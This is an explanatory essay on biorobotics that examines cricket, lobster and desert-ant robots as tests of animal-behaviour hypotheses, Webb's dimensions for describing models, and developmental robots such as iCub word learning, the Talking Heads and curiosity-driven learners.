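Jakobi's T-maze network only had to take the correct turn, so it did not have to work like a rat's brain. A biorobot, built to test a hypothesis about a living creature, has to behave as the creature does and, if possible, for the same reason. Webb (2000), in *What does robotics offer animal behavior*, asked whether such machines give biologists anything beyond the "gimmick" of resembling an animal. The most useful evidence comes from projects that gave a robot and an animal the same task in much the same surroundings.

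### How a female cricket finds a male

A male cricket sings by rubbing one wing against the other, and a female can find him by the song alone, even in complete darkness. According to Webb and Harrison's *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, she has to tell the song of her own species from other sounds, work out where it is coming from and, if several males are singing, go to one of them without dithering. In the species *Gryllus bimaculatus*, a song is a series of chirps, each made of four bursts of sound called syllables. A syllable lasts about 20 milliseconds and has a frequency of 4.7 kilohertz. Females are choosy about both the frequency and the rate at which syllables repeat. Webb's robots tested the intuitive idea that a female needs two separate steps, first recognising the song and then locating it.

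Locating the song is already difficult because a cricket's ears, which are on her front legs, are only 1 or 2 centimetres apart. The sound waves are 6 or 7 centimetres long, so the song is about equally loud at both ears. But a tube joins the ears, and each eardrum responds to the difference between the sound outside and the sound arriving through the tube from the other side. The robots imitate this with two microphones 18 millimetres apart. A circuit delays each microphone's signal by 53 microseconds (millionths of a second) and subtracts it from the signal on the other side.

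Suppose the song comes from directly left, so it reaches the right microphone about 53 microseconds after the left one. The circuit delays the right-hand signal by another 53 microseconds, which puts it 106 microseconds behind the left-hand signal, or half a cycle at 4.7 kilohertz. Subtracting two waves half a cycle apart doubles the amplitude, so the left ear's output is strong. For the right ear's output, the circuit delays the left-hand signal instead. This delay exactly makes up for the time the sound took to cross, so the two signals cancel.

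In general, if f is the frequency, τ the circuit's delay and T the time by which the sound reaches the left microphone first, the outputs compared with a single microphone are

left = 2|sin πf(τ + T)|, right = 2|sin πf(τ − T)|.

For a song 30 degrees to the left, T is about 26 microseconds, and the outputs are 1.84 and 0.77. At 9.4 kilohertz, the outputs are 1.44 and 1.42, and they are nearly equal for every other direction too. A cricket with such ears could not tell where a song at that frequency was coming from. Real crickets' ears are more complicated, with further openings on the body and membranes that add to the delay.

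According to the University of Edinburgh's *Phonotaxis in crickets and robots*, Webb's first robot cricket was made of Lego and was larger and slower than its successors. It was a rough but complete model, from the microphones to the wheels. Webb prefers to begin this way and improve the accuracy step by step, because projects that aim for full accuracy from the start tend never to be finished.

Henrik Lund, Webb and John Hallam then put a new hearing circuit on a Khepera, the small wheeled robot that Jakobi also used. The circuit could process sound at a cricket's speed, so they could play the robot recordings of real crickets and repeat experiments that biologists had done on the animals. When they played two songs of different frequencies at once, the robot was more likely to approach the one at 4.7 kilohertz. The spacing of the microphones and the length of the delay were enough to produce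 this preference, although nothing in the robot's program filtered sounds by frequency. This may be only part of the explanation for real crickets, which also have receptors tuned to particular frequencies.

### Four neurons

The next version, by Webb and Tom Scutt, replaced the robot's controller with four simulated neurons. Two represent AN1, a pair of neurons that physiologists had identified in the cricket's thorax. Each AN1 neuron receives signals from one ear and fires sooner when the sound there is louder. The other two are motor neurons, which turn the robot left or right when they fire. Each AN1 neuron excites the motor neuron on its own side and weakens the connection between the AN1 and motor neurons on the other side, so whichever AN1 neuron fires first determines the direction of the turn.

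The circuit is selective because of how its connections behave, and has no component for recognising a song. A connection weakens as signals pass through it and needs silence to recover, so only the start of each syllable has much effect. One start is not enough to make a motor neuron fire, and its effect soon fades, so several must arrive close together.

Invented numbers can illustrate how this selects a rhythm. Suppose a syllable that follows a long enough silence adds 1 unit of charge to the motor neuron, which fires at 1.5 units and loses half its charge every 40 milliseconds. In a very fast song, the connection has no time to recover, so later syllables add only 0.3 units.

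| Time from one syllable to the next | Charge after each of four syllables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 ms | 1.00, 1.03, 1.06, 1.07 | Never fires |
| 42 ms | 1.00, 1.48, 1.72 | Fires at the third syllable |
| 74 ms | 1.00, 1.28, 1.35, 1.38 | Never fires |

Webb and Scutt tested the real circuit by letting the robot turn on the spot but not move forward, roughly like a cricket on a treadmill. They played songs with nine intervals between syllables, from 18 to 82 milliseconds. The robot tracked the speaker at intervals from 26 to 58 milliseconds, most closely between 34 and 50. It ignored faster and slower songs, a pattern very similar to the preferences of crickets.

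Other tests concerned behaviour that biologists had taken as evidence of a separate recognition step. When a song comes from directly overhead, a cricket can't tell which way to go, but she changes speed and turns as if she were tracking something. She seems to have recognised the song but be unable to find it. The robot behaved similarly, because tiny differences between its two hearing circuits kept setting off turns. When experimenters also played a continuous tone from one side, both the crickets and the robot turned away from it. The tone had masked the song's rhythm on that side of the robot, so only the other side had a pattern that could make a motor neuron fire.

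The robot even seemed to choose between males. When two speakers played the same song, it went towards one without wavering between them. If the volumes differed, it went to the louder speaker, and if one song had a syllable every 40 milliseconds and the other every 60, it went to the faster one. Crickets do these things too, and Webb and Scutt had not designed the circuit to make choices.

Webb and Harrison later gave a larger robot a second reflex, which insects use to hold a straight course. If the scene appears to rotate, the animal turns to compensate. When the robot simply added this reflex to its response to sound, the reflex undid its turns towards the speaker, because each turn made the scene rotate. The robot worked once the response to sound switched off the visual reflex during a turn. With its left motor running 20 per cent too fast, it reached the speaker in only five of ten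 trials without the reflex, but with the reflex it did about as well as a robot without the motor fault. This result also weakened the argument that crickets add the two responses together. Biologists had inferred this from the animals' average direction of walking, but a cricket that switched between the responses would have the same average.

Webb and Harrison claimed that nothing then known about the female cricket's behaviour required a more complicated explanation than the four-neuron circuit. They did not claim that she uses only four neurons to find males, and a cricket has around 100,000 times that many.

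### What crickets turned out to do

But within a few years, James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig's experiments on real crickets had produced two findings that the four-neuron circuit could not account for, according to Webb and Reeve's *Robot Models of Cricket Auditory Behaviour*.

The first was a failed prediction. If the neuron that fires first decides the turn, a cricket that hears sounds from both sides should turn towards the one that starts slightly earlier, but crickets did not do this.

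The second came from recording the animals' steering to the millisecond. Crickets turn slightly towards each syllable within about 50 milliseconds. When syllables alternate between left and right, the crickets steer left and right in time. One syllable is not enough to identify a rhythm, so this steering cannot depend on recognising the song, or on adding up several syllables as the robot's motor neurons did. Crickets even turned towards chirps with the wrong rhythm, which they normally ignore, if these came in the middle of a correct song. It appears that a quick reflex steers towards any sound, and that a separate process recognises the song and turns the reflex up or down over 2 to 5 seconds.

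Female crickets seem to have a separate recognition process, although the robot worked without one. Webb was right that the steering itself could be very simple. But the robot's heading matched the crickets' in tests lasting several seconds, and that measure is too coarse to distinguish the two mechanisms.

Webb and Reeve built the new findings into another circuit, in which AN1 has a fairly direct connection to the motors. A "gate" neuron normally blocks this connection, and neurons that respond to the right rhythm lift the block. The robot now turns to each syllable of a song that alternates between two speakers, and turns more strongly once the right rhythm has been playing. However, no plausible settings gave it quite the same timing as a cricket. When it is free to move about a room, it also follows smooth curves, whereas crickets walk in nearly straight lines, pause and turn sharply.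 Reeve, Webb and colleagues (2005), in *New technologies for testing a model of cricket phonotaxis*, also tried the model on an outdoor robot. The sound outdoors was more natural, but the robot's wide turning circle made it harder to reproduce a cricket's path.

### A lobster robot in moving water

A rule that steers towards the stronger scent works well for a simulated cart in a smooth gradient, but the sea rarely provides one. Grasso (2001), in *Invertebrate-Inspired Sensory-Motor Systems and Autonomous, Olfactory-Guided Exploration*, explains why, using the Reynolds number,

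Re = lU/ν,

where l is the size of the region of interest, U the speed of the fluid and ν its viscosity. Below 1, viscosity holds a scent together in one continuous patch. Above 1 it begins to break up, and the higher the number, the greater the turbulence. For a nematode worm, with l at 0.05 millimetres and U at 0.2 millimetres per second, the number in water is about 0.01. For two sensors 3 centimetres apart in a current of 5 centimetres per second, it is about 1,500. An animal of that size meets scattered patches of scent with clean water in between.

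Many crustaceans and insects have a pair of smell organs, and biologists had long supposed that these animals compare the two and turn towards the stronger side, a behaviour called tropotaxis. Thomas Consi, an engineer at MIT, worked with the lobster biologist Jelle Atema on a robot that could test the idea. MIT News' *Sea Grant unveils robotlobster* describes a lobster-sized robot meant to duplicate the animal's chemical sense. It had two separate sensors in place of the antennules, the small pair of antennae with which a lobster smells.

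In *Biomimetic robot lobster performs chemo-orientation in turbulence*, Grasso, Consi and colleagues (2000) tested a robot lobster in a turbulent plume whose statistics they had measured. Rules based on its two sensor readings worked only within a limited range. Overall, the robot took more winding paths than a lobster and found the source less often. They concluded that lobsters must have some other, still unidentified way of coping with a scent that keeps disappearing.

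Suppose, for example, that the source is ahead and to the left, so that at any moment the left sensor has a 12 per cent chance of being in a patch of scent and the right sensor an 8 per cent chance, independently. In 82 per cent of readings the two sensors agree and the robot gets no information about direction. When they differ, the stronger side is the wrong one 39 per cent of the time. The robot could average its readings, but it would need about 450 of them before the difference stood out clearly from chance, which would take 45 seconds in one place at ten independent readings a second. Grasso and colleagues note that lobsters reach the source faster than any method that averages the scent over time would allow.

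Webb says the experiment "ruled out" the hypothesis that lobsters steer by the momentary difference. This slightly overstates the result, since the rule worked in some conditions and a lobster might use it there, or combine it with something else. Blue crabs and many moths head upstream, or upwind, while they can smell the target and move across the flow when they lose it. Webster (2012) combined this strategy with a comparison between left and right, in a machine whose sensors were arranged like a blue crab's. The machine moved upstream when scent spiked above a threshold, and steered across the current according to the contrast between the two sides. Roughly 80 per cent of its tracks ended near the source. Comparing two sides therefore seems useful in turbulence, but not sufficient without a sense of the current.

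### An ant robot in the Sahara

The desert ant *Cataglyphis* wanders far from its nest for food and then heads home. Webb describes a robot that Dimitrios Lambrinos and colleagues built to test ideas about how the ant does this, and which they ran in the region where the ant lives.

The ant navigates partly by path integration, keeping a running total of the distance and direction it has travelled so that it always knows the way back. It needs a compass because small errors in turning add up. Insects can read direction from the pattern of polarised light in the sky, using three types of neuron that respond to light polarised at different angles. The robot had sensors arranged in the same way. Biologists had proposed that the ant turns round until the response peaks, which tells it where the sun lies. Lambrinos and colleagues compared this with a new idea, that the ant works out its direction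 from all three responses at once. The second method was much more efficient because the robot did not have to turn a full circle each time it checked its heading. The compass also reduced the robot's error in returning to its starting point.

Researchers also used the robot to test how ants use landmarks. A camera pointing at a cone-shaped mirror gave it a view of the whole horizon. According to the established "snapshot" theory, an ant remembers the view from its nest and moves to make its current view match. Using this method, the robot found its way back among the same black cylinders that biologists had used with ants.

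It then did so with a much simpler memory. Each landmark counts as an arrow of length 1 that points towards it, and the robot stores only the average of the arrows, which is two numbers. Suppose one landmark is 10 metres north of the nest and another is 10 metres east. The average arrow at the nest is (0.50, 0.50), with the eastward part first. At a spot 5 metres south of the nest, it is (0.45, 0.72). Subtracting the stored average leaves (−0.05, 0.22), which points 13 degrees west of north. The nest is due north, so the robot would set off in nearly the right direction.

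Both methods brought the robot home, so its success doesn't show which one ants use. Ralf Möller later built the simpler method in analogue electronics and tested it on a robot, repeating bee experiments in which landmarks had been moved or removed. Such tests are more informative because two methods that work equally well in a normal scene may fail differently in an altered one.

Lambrinos and colleagues warned against comparing how precisely the ant and the robot got home, because their size and means of propulsion were "completely different". An error of 10 centimetres is about ten body lengths for an ant, but only a fifth of a body length for a robot half a metre long. A wheel slipping in the sand is no evidence of how an ant measures distance on six legs. The two can still be compared in other respects, such as where each searches after someone has shifted a landmark.

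### Seven ways in which models differ

Researchers can use Webb's seven dimensions to state what a robot or simulation is supposed to have in common with its target.

| Dimension | Question | Cricket robot (four neurons) | Lobster robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does it test a hypothesis about a real animal? | Yes, how females find males | Yes, how lobsters follow a scent | Yes, how desert ants get home |
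| Level | What are its basic units? | Single neurons | A steering rule | Neurons for the compass, a geometric rule for landmarks |
| Generality | How many kinds of animal does it cover? | Crickets with similar songs | Potentially any animal with paired smell organs | Ants, and perhaps bees |
| Abstraction | How much does it leave out? | Legs and nearly all of the brain | The nervous system | Legs and most of the brain |
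| Structural accuracy | Does it work as the animal does? | The ears roughly do, the circuit does not | Apparently not | The compass sensor is close, the landmark rule uncertain |
| Match | Does it behave as the animal does? | Closely over seconds, not over milliseconds | Only in some conditions | It gets home, but precision is not comparable |
| Medium | What is it made of? | Microphones, wheels and simulated neurons | Chemical sensors on a robot in water | Light sensors and a camera on a vehicle |

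Webb separates the dimensions because people often assume that a model that scores well on one must score well on another. Most robots with "neural network" controllers have little to do with biology, even though a model built from neurons sounds more accurate than one built from rules. Abstract models aren't necessarily general either, though they sound it. Logical reasoning is abstract but few animals do it, while the electrical properties of nerve cell membranes are quite concrete and nearly universal. The lobster robot was inaccurate but still relevant, because biologists learned something from finding that it did not work like a lobster.

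Several commentators on Webb's article read the dimensions as tests that a good model must pass. Webb replied that they only describe a model, and that which of them matter depends on the question. For these three robots the most important is probably match, which Webb admits most biorobotics studies still assess poorly. One team reported only that their robot's overall behaviour "looked quite similar to that of a real moth".

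### What a failure or a success is worth

Irene Pepperberg, who studies learning in parrots, objected in a commentary on Webb's article that the lobster robot might have failed simply because its sensors were too poor. This worry is reasonable, and another team had put real moth antennae on a robot because they were 10,000 times more sensitive than any available gas sensor. But better sensors would not remove the clean water between patches of scent, and the robot in the made-up case above went wrong even with perfect sensors. To answer Pepperberg fully, someone would have to show that the robot could find the source with the same sensors and a different rule.

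This is because a robot experiment always tests a hypothesis together with the robot's sensors, its motors and whatever else the builder had to add. Suppose a biologist is 50 per cent confident that lobsters use the two-sensor rule. If they do, a properly working robot with the rule should find the source 90 per cent of the time. If they don't, the rule might still work, say 50 per cent of the time. There is also a 30 per cent chance that some other part of the robot is inadequate, in which case the robot always fails. By Bayes' theorem, the biologist's confidence after one trial should be as follows.

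| Result | Other parts possibly inadequate | Other parts known to be adequate |
|---|---|---|
| The robot fails | 36% | 17% |
| The robot succeeds | 64% | 64% |

Checking the robot's other parts makes a failure much more informative but adds nothing to a success, since a robot that succeeded must have had adequate parts. A success is less informative the more likely it is that the rule would work even if lobsters did not use it.

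*Biorobotic Experiments for the Discovery of Biological Mechanisms* (Datteri and Tamburrini, 2007) sets out what a good experiment of this kind requires. The builder has to translate the description of the biological mechanism into a description of the robot's mechanism, and to separate the features that represent something in the animal from implementation details. In the cricket robot, the delay between the microphones represents the tube between the ears, while the wheels, which replace the legs, are an implementation detail. Webb and Harrison justified the wheels by pointing out that nearly all the data on crickets concerned the path of the whole body. Once Webb and Reeve wanted to compare pauses and sharp turns, the wheels became a possible reason why the robot's movements didn't match the cricket's.

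Datteri and Tamburrini also ask for calibration experiments before the main one. When Webb and Harrison moved their circuit to a larger robot, they first ran it without the visual reflex to check that it still responded to sound. The new robot covered several metres and was exposed to a wider range of volumes, so they had to compress the signal before it reached the neurons. Without this preliminary work, they might have blamed the visual reflex for a problem caused by the volume.

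The experimenter must also watch the surroundings for anything that might disturb the robot. In those first trials the larger robot missed the speaker in 2 of 22 attempts, which Webb and Harrison attributed mainly to echoes in a room without soundproofing. Their explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing if they had measured the echoes, because one can defend any hypothesis by finding an explanation after a trial fails. Grasso and colleagues were in a better position because they had measured their plume. Datteri and Tamburrini (2006), in *Bio-robotic experiments and scientific method*, extend the requirement to the animal, since biologists also need to know the conditions in which its behaviour is normal.

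The argument from the robot to the animal depends on all these assumptions, so someone who rejects one of them can reject the conclusion. The RobotiCSS Lab, which Datteri belongs to, still asks whether machines so different from animals in their materials and workings can provide knowledge about them. The lab is starting a five-year project on robots as experimental tools in 2026.

Even a faultless experiment leaves the problem of underdetermination, since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Ralph Miller and Francisco Arcediano, who study learning in live animals, illustrate this with a crate holding four rows of three bottles. Someone can get the answer 12 by counting the bottles, by multiplying 4 by 3, or by adding up the tops and bottoms and dividing by two, and nobody can tell from the answer which method they used. Miller and Arcediano conclude that a model's success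 can't justify accepting it, and that models are mainly useful for suggesting experiments on animals.

Webb accepts the logic but thinks a robot's success can still be informative. If a robot known to lack some ability behaves like an animal, the behaviour alone is not good evidence that the animal has the ability. The cricket robot's response to the overhead speaker was a success of this kind. Pepperberg points out that an animal may use a complicated mechanism even where a simple one would do, and the cricket turned out to do so. It does have a separate recognition process, but the test with the robot had shown that one argument for this was bad, and biologists needed better experiments to establish it.

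Sometimes two mechanisms that explain the same preference lead to different predictions. Webb and Reeve describe a simulated neuron that recognises a rhythm by resonance, as a child on a swing goes higher if the pushes come at the right moments. A neuron tuned to 25 pulses a second also responds about half as strongly to 12.5, because a push on every second swing still helps. A circuit that adds up closely spaced pulses should have no such second peak. The bushcricket *Tettigonia cantans* has one, but experiments on *Gryllus bimaculatus* have not found the same pattern. Webb and Reeve still do not know which of these mechanisms, if either, the cricket uses.

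### Aeroplanes and birds

Balasubramaniam and Feldman object more generally to learning about animals from machines. They say that aeroplanes have taught biologists little about how birds control their flight, and they think this would remain true even if engineers built an aeroplane that flapped its wings and landed softly.

Balasubramaniam and Feldman's main example is the human arm. Reflexes resist anything that pushes the arm out of position, so it is puzzling that people can move it at will without their reflexes opposing the movement. Balasubramaniam and Feldman propose that the nervous system resets the muscle lengths at which the reflexes start to act, so that the reflexes resist movement away from the new position instead of the old one. Many robotic models instead calculate the forces needed to move the arm. According to Balasubramaniam and Feldman, such models imply that the muscles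 must keep working to hold the arm in its new position, whereas people can relax their muscles and the arm stays there.

Webb replied that aeroplanes are irrelevant because nobody built them to represent a hypothesis about birds. The same goes for thermostats and chess computers, which Balasubramaniam and Feldman also mention. Webb suggests that if the usual robotic models of the arm contradict what people can see for themselves, and a better theory exists, researchers could put that theory into a robot.

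This answers the part of the objection that concerns aeroplanes. But Balasubramaniam and Feldman are right that modelling the physics correctly does not show how an animal controls its body. The robot cricket's ears worked on the same principle as a real cricket's, but its steering circuit was still wrong.

In 2001 Ernst Niebur and colleagues, who work between biology and robotics, wrote that they could not say whether any robot model had yet made a non-trivial prediction that was later confirmed in animals. In reply, Webb cited a robot that Thomas Sugar and Michael McBeath had programmed to catch balls. A fielder running to a catch could hold the eyes still and judge how the ball's image moves across them, or could follow the ball and judge how the eyes have to move. Earlier theories had treated the two methods as equivalent. On the robot, following the ball worked better when there was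 noise. This prompted Sugar and McBeath to study human fielders, and they report that people also appear to follow the ball. The finding is modest, but it concerns how a body is controlled, and it came from a difference between the methods that the theories had not revealed on paper.

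## Robots as models of human development and language

Sugar and McBeath programmed their robot to catch balls, but a child has to learn how. Researchers in developmental robotics test ideas about how children develop by building real or simulated robots that learn abilities from their own experience.

One reason psychologists took an interest in robots is that babies largely determine what they experience. An infant who turns her head to the left sees whatever is there, and for the moment can't learn about the toy on the right. *Developing embodied cognition*, a review of research on children's concepts, reports that how children handle objects influences how they think about them. A verbal theory can leave out where a child was looking when she "associated" a word with a thing. So can a computer model without a body, because its programmer gives it words already paired with things.

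In *What do we learn about development from baby robots?*, Oudeyer (2016) says that experimenters can vary a robot's body, which they cannot do with a baby's. For example, researchers can give Poppy, a 3D-printed robot, straight or bent thighs and see what difference this makes to learning a skill. Alan Turing had already proposed simulating a child's mind and then educating it, but he pictured the child's brain as a notebook with "lots of blank sheets". Oudeyer thinks this overlooked the body and the constraints that any real learner needs.

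Oudeyer's first example is the passive dynamic walker, a pair of legs that walks downhill without a motor. He argues that its gait is neither innate nor learned, since it has no genes and does not learn. But an engineer chose the length of its legs and the shape of its feet, and in a baby, genes do much to determine these features.

### Learning a name while sitting or standing

Toddlers can attach a name to a toy that is out of sight. In one standard task, an experimenter repeatedly shows a child one toy on the left and another on the right, hides both, draws the child's attention to the left and says "modi". When later asked for the modi, children tend to choose the toy that had been on the left.

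An earlier model explained this by location, since the word and the toy had occurred in the same place, but it did not specify whether "place" meant a position in the room or a position relative to the child's body. Morse, Benitez and colleagues (2015), in *Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects*, had to choose because their robot, a humanoid called iCub, could see a toy only by turning towards it. They defined place relative to the body, using the angles of the robot's eyes, head and torso.

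The controller had separate networks for words, objects and postures, with no direct connection between words and objects. When the robot heard "modi", the word activated the posture in which the robot had first heard it, and that posture activated the object the robot had seen while in that posture.

This design led to the new prediction that a child who sits to look at the toys but stands to hear the name will not attach the name to either toy. In another version of the task, the experimenter names a visible toy in the place where the other toy has always been. Standing up should then help the child learn the name, because it separates the name from the child's memories of the other toy.

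Counting the sightings of each toy shows why. In the experiments with children, each toy appeared in its usual place five times, four before the naming and once after. Suppose that each sighting adds one link between the toy and the child's posture, and that the name leads only to toys linked with the posture in which the child heard it.

| During naming | Posture during naming | Links to named toy | Links to other toy | Robot chose named object | Toddlers chose named toy |
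|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both toys hidden | Same as before | 5 | 0 | 71% | 71% |
| Both toys hidden | Changed | 0 | 0 | 42% | 41% |
| Named toy in the other's place | Same as before | 1 | 5 | 36% | Less often than chance |
| Named toy in the other's place | Changed | 1 | 0 | 61% | No better than chance |

The robot results come from 20 runs per condition. The paper also gives the third robot figure as 42 per cent, but 36 fits the statistical test reported with it. The team then tested 64 toddlers aged about 16 months, with 16 toddlers in each condition. As the model predicted, changing posture made them worse at the first task and better at the second, and both differences were statistically significant.

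The second task rules out the explanation that standing up merely distracted the children, because distraction would have made them do worse at both tasks. However, a child might treat standing up as the start of a new episode and connect only things that happen in the same episode, regardless of her posture. Morse and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible. One way to distinguish the effect of posture from that of a new episode would be to keep the child sitting and change something else at the moment of naming, such as the colour of the tablecloth.

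The robot's averages were within 2 percentage points of the children's, but the team reported the learning rate that best fitted the children's results, which makes the close match less impressive. The qualitative differences between conditions are better evidence than the exact percentages because they also appeared at a much higher learning rate.

In the first condition, the robots' scores also varied more between individuals than the toddlers' did. Each robot and each toddler took four tests. The standard deviation of their scores would be about 0.23 if every individual had a 71 per cent chance of being right on each test, and about 0.45 if 71 per cent of them were always right and the rest always wrong. The toddlers' figure was 0.20 and the robots' was 0.41. It seems that most robots had firmly learned either the right object or the wrong one, while a typical toddler only leaned towards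 the right toy. Morse and colleagues attribute the robots' greater variability to noise in the camera images, but it could also mean that toddlers choose between competing memories differently.

Still, the study produced a prediction that the earlier model did not, and children then behaved as predicted, which few robot models of people have achieved.

### How the Talking Heads came to share words

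The experimenter who supplied the word "modi" already knew what it meant. Luc Steels instead wanted to know how a group could come to share a vocabulary when none of its members started with one. *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, by Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, describes the Talking Heads experiment, in which pairs of movable cameras in Paris, Brussels, Tokyo and other cities faced whiteboards covered in coloured shapes. Programs called agents travelled between the cameras over the internet and took turns using them as bodies.

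In each game, one agent chose a shape and looked for a category that distinguished it from the others on the board, such as "left" or "red". If it had no suitable category, it made one, for example by dividing the range of horizontal positions in two. If it had no word for the category, it invented one at random. The other agent guessed which shape the word referred to and pointed its camera at it. After a correct guess, both agents raised their scores for that pairing of word and meaning and lowered their scores for competing pairings. After a wrong guess, the speaker pointed to the right shape, and the hearer tried to work out what the word meant.

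Misunderstandings could last a long time. Some agents used "bozopite" for shapes with a large area, and others used it for wide shapes. Because large shapes are usually wide as well, the two groups communicated well enough at first. After they had seen enough tall, narrow shapes, one meaning replaced the other.

The first run lasted four months in 1999. Nearly 2,000 agents played 400,000 games, an average of about 400 each, since every game had two players. The games produced 8,000 words, of which about 100 formed a stable core. Some of the words came from members of the public, who could teach them to agents through a website.

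In separate simulations with 20 agents, the team varied how quickly new agents replaced existing ones. The vocabulary survived when one agent was replaced every 100 games but collapsed when one was replaced every 10. An average agent took part in about 200 games before leaving at the slower rate but only 20 at the faster rate, which was too few to learn the words and pass them on. In other simulations, no shared vocabulary formed when pointing was very unreliable, but a vocabulary that had already formed survived the same amount of error.

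In *On the Impact of Robotics in Behavioral and Cognitive Sciences*, Oudeyer (2010) distinguishes robots that test a specific hypothesis from those that serve as proofs of concept or as tools for exploration. The Talking Heads are a proof of concept, showing that a group can reach a common vocabulary without central control, categories shared from the start, or any understanding of each other's minds.

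The last of these needs qualifying, because the programmers had written scripts that made every agent take turns, cooperate and point, and people may need some understanding of others' minds to do those things. Steels and colleagues also believe that the conditions their agents needed must have been present when human language began. This doesn't follow, because agents of a different design might have needed different conditions, and so might our ancestors.

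### Robots that choose what to practise

The Talking Heads played only the game their programmers gave them, whereas children also find things to do for themselves. Most infants learn to control their necks, roll over, sit and stand in roughly that order, but some follow a different path. A built-in timetable that occasionally goes wrong could explain this. Oudeyer describes the Playground Experiment, which explored whether curiosity could produce such stages without a timetable.

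A robot sat among objects, with another robot nearby. It tried out actions, predicted their effects and mostly repeated those where its predictions were improving. Suppose its prediction error falls from 0.40 to 0.25 when it bites a toy, stays at 0.02 when it waves a leg, and stays at 0.60 when it listens to random noise. It will keep biting the toy, because that is the only action whose effects it is getting better at predicting. Once it can predict the results of a bite, its progress stops and it turns to something else. A robot that always chose the action it predicted worst would listen to the noise forever.

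The robot began with fairly random movements. It often then used its legs to touch things, later grasped an object with its mouth, and finally exchanged sounds with the other robot. Nobody had programmed this order. In repeated runs with the same settings, the same stages often appeared, but some robots reversed them or did something else. This shows that one mechanism could produce both the usual order and the exceptions to it. It does not show that infants use the same mechanism, although Oudeyer points to experiments in which infants prefer things of intermediate complexity. The builders also influenced the order by deciding what was within reach, including a second robot to exchange sounds with.

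*Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2026) uses a related form of curiosity to study how children understand sentences they have never heard before. Its simulated robot, which resembles a small truck with a crane, receives commands made of a verb, a colour and a shape, such as "watch magenta pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 commands. The robot practised 60 of them, and the other 120 were kept for testing.

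Leaving out some technical details, the robot learns to seek

R = r + ηD(q‖p) + αH.

Here r is a reward for carrying out the command, H measures how varied the robot's movements are, and D measures how much an observation changes the robot's beliefs, from p before it to q after it. The constants η and α weight the last two terms. Suppose the robot assigns a 50 per cent chance to a dumbbell rolling when pushed, and raises this to 90 per cent after a push. D is then 0.37. If another push raises the estimate from 90 to 91 per cent, D is only 0.0006, so the robot has little reason to push again.

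After 60,000 rounds of training, ten curious robots carried out 85 per cent of the commands they had never practised, compared with 41 per cent for robots without curiosity. With twice as much training, the robots without curiosity reached 81 per cent, so curiosity mainly makes learning faster in this model.

Robots with a smaller vocabulary did much worse at new commands. They again practised a third of their 48 possible commands, and succeeded at only 29 per cent of the rest. Tinker and colleagues conclude that a larger set of combinable words helps a learner generalise. But the robots with the larger vocabulary had practised 60 commands containing 17 different words, while those with the smaller one had practised 16 commands containing 11. The robots with the smaller vocabulary had therefore met each word in fewer combinations, which could account for at least part of the difference.

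In another experiment, two of the commands had swapped meanings. Nine of ten robots did fairly well on these exceptions at first, then got worse as they learned the general rule, and finally recovered. Children do something similar when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. Average success on the exceptions was only 51 per cent at the end, and individual robots ranged from 5 to 90 per cent.

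These results reproduce patterns that psychologists already knew, and Tinker and colleagues did not test any children. As they note, earlier neural networks without bodies had also produced the dip in performance, so a body is not necessary for it. The training is also hard to reconcile with their starting question of how infants learn so much from so little. The robots needed tens of thousands of trials, whereas infants of 10 to 11 months generalised from four examples in a study that Tinker and colleagues cite.

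### Finding out which body is one's own

A learner that is curious about what its arm can do must be able to tell the arm from everything else. Learning to make this distinction may begin in the womb, where touch is the first sense to develop. *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2018) describes Mori and Kuniyoshi's simulation of a fetus with muscles, bones and more than 1,500 touch sensors. The simulated fetus developed kicks and jerks similar to those of real fetuses when the sensors were denser in some places than in others, as they naturally are, but not when they were evenly spread.

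The kicks and jerks were a known result, but the comparison between the two layouts was new. It suggests that the layout of the skin's sensors helps shape early movement. Making this comparison on a real fetus would be unethical, which makes the simulation useful but also means that nobody can check its most interesting result directly.

After birth, babies touch their own bodies a great deal. When a baby's finger touches its forearm, the baby feels the contact in both places, which doesn't happen when the finger touches a blanket. Alessandro Roncone and colleagues used self-touch to calibrate an iCub, a robot with more than 4,000 touch sensors. If the robot's model of its body places the fingertip 2 centimetres from the spot on the forearm where the sensors detect contact, the model must be wrong, and the robot can correct it. This shows that self-touch provides enough information for a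 robot to improve its body model, but not that babies use it for that purpose.

In *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model*, Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) placed a simulated humanoid on its back under a revolving mobile, like a baby in a cot. The robot moved its arms while a neural network received its camera images and joint angles. One part of the network had to reconstruct both the joint angles and the image, so it came to represent the robot's own limbs, which moved with the joints. The other part came to represent the mobile, which turned regardless of what the robot did. A second network, which predicted how the scene would change, learned faster when this division was already in place.

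Manneschi and colleagues show that a learner can distinguish its body from the world by correlating what it sees with how it moves, at least when the world is a mobile against a black background. They don't claim that infants' brains work like their networks. If a string tied the mobile to the robot's wrist, the mobile would move with the arm, and a network that relied on correlation alone could mistake it for part of the body. Psychologists could test whether babies make the same mistake.

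### What the robots did not have to learn

The builders of all these robots solved some of the infant's problems in advance. Morse and colleagues used speech recognition software, so their robot never had to pick out "modi" from a stream of sound. The Talking Heads received each other's words without error, and their software had already divided each image into separate shapes. When Steels and colleagues added frequent errors to the words transmitted in a simulation, no shared vocabulary formed at first. Whether a mechanism works at all can therefore depend on the quality of its input, and a child has to find words and objects in a noisy, cluttered room.

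The robots also had much less experience than the children. Each of Morse and colleagues' networks learned about two objects in a single short session, whereas the toddlers had been looking, listening and handling things for 16 months. The children may have learned to use posture in that time, or they may have been born with the tendency, and experiments on a robot with the connection built in can't show which. The command-following robots trained for far longer, but they encountered only five shapes in six colours.

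The robots' bodies also differ from an infant's. The iCub that stood in for 16-month-olds is about the size of a four-year-old. Hoffmann and Pfeifer acknowledge that even the most lifelike humanoids lack pain sensors, sweat glands and muscles that get sore, but they argue that all scientific explanations leave things out, and that a robot and a person can follow the same principles even if the details differ. This is a reasonable defence of the posture experiment, because both iCub and a toddler have to turn towards a toy to see it. It would not work for a simulated fetus with the wrong touch sensors, because that experiment was about the sensors' layout.

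### From grasping a glass to understanding justice

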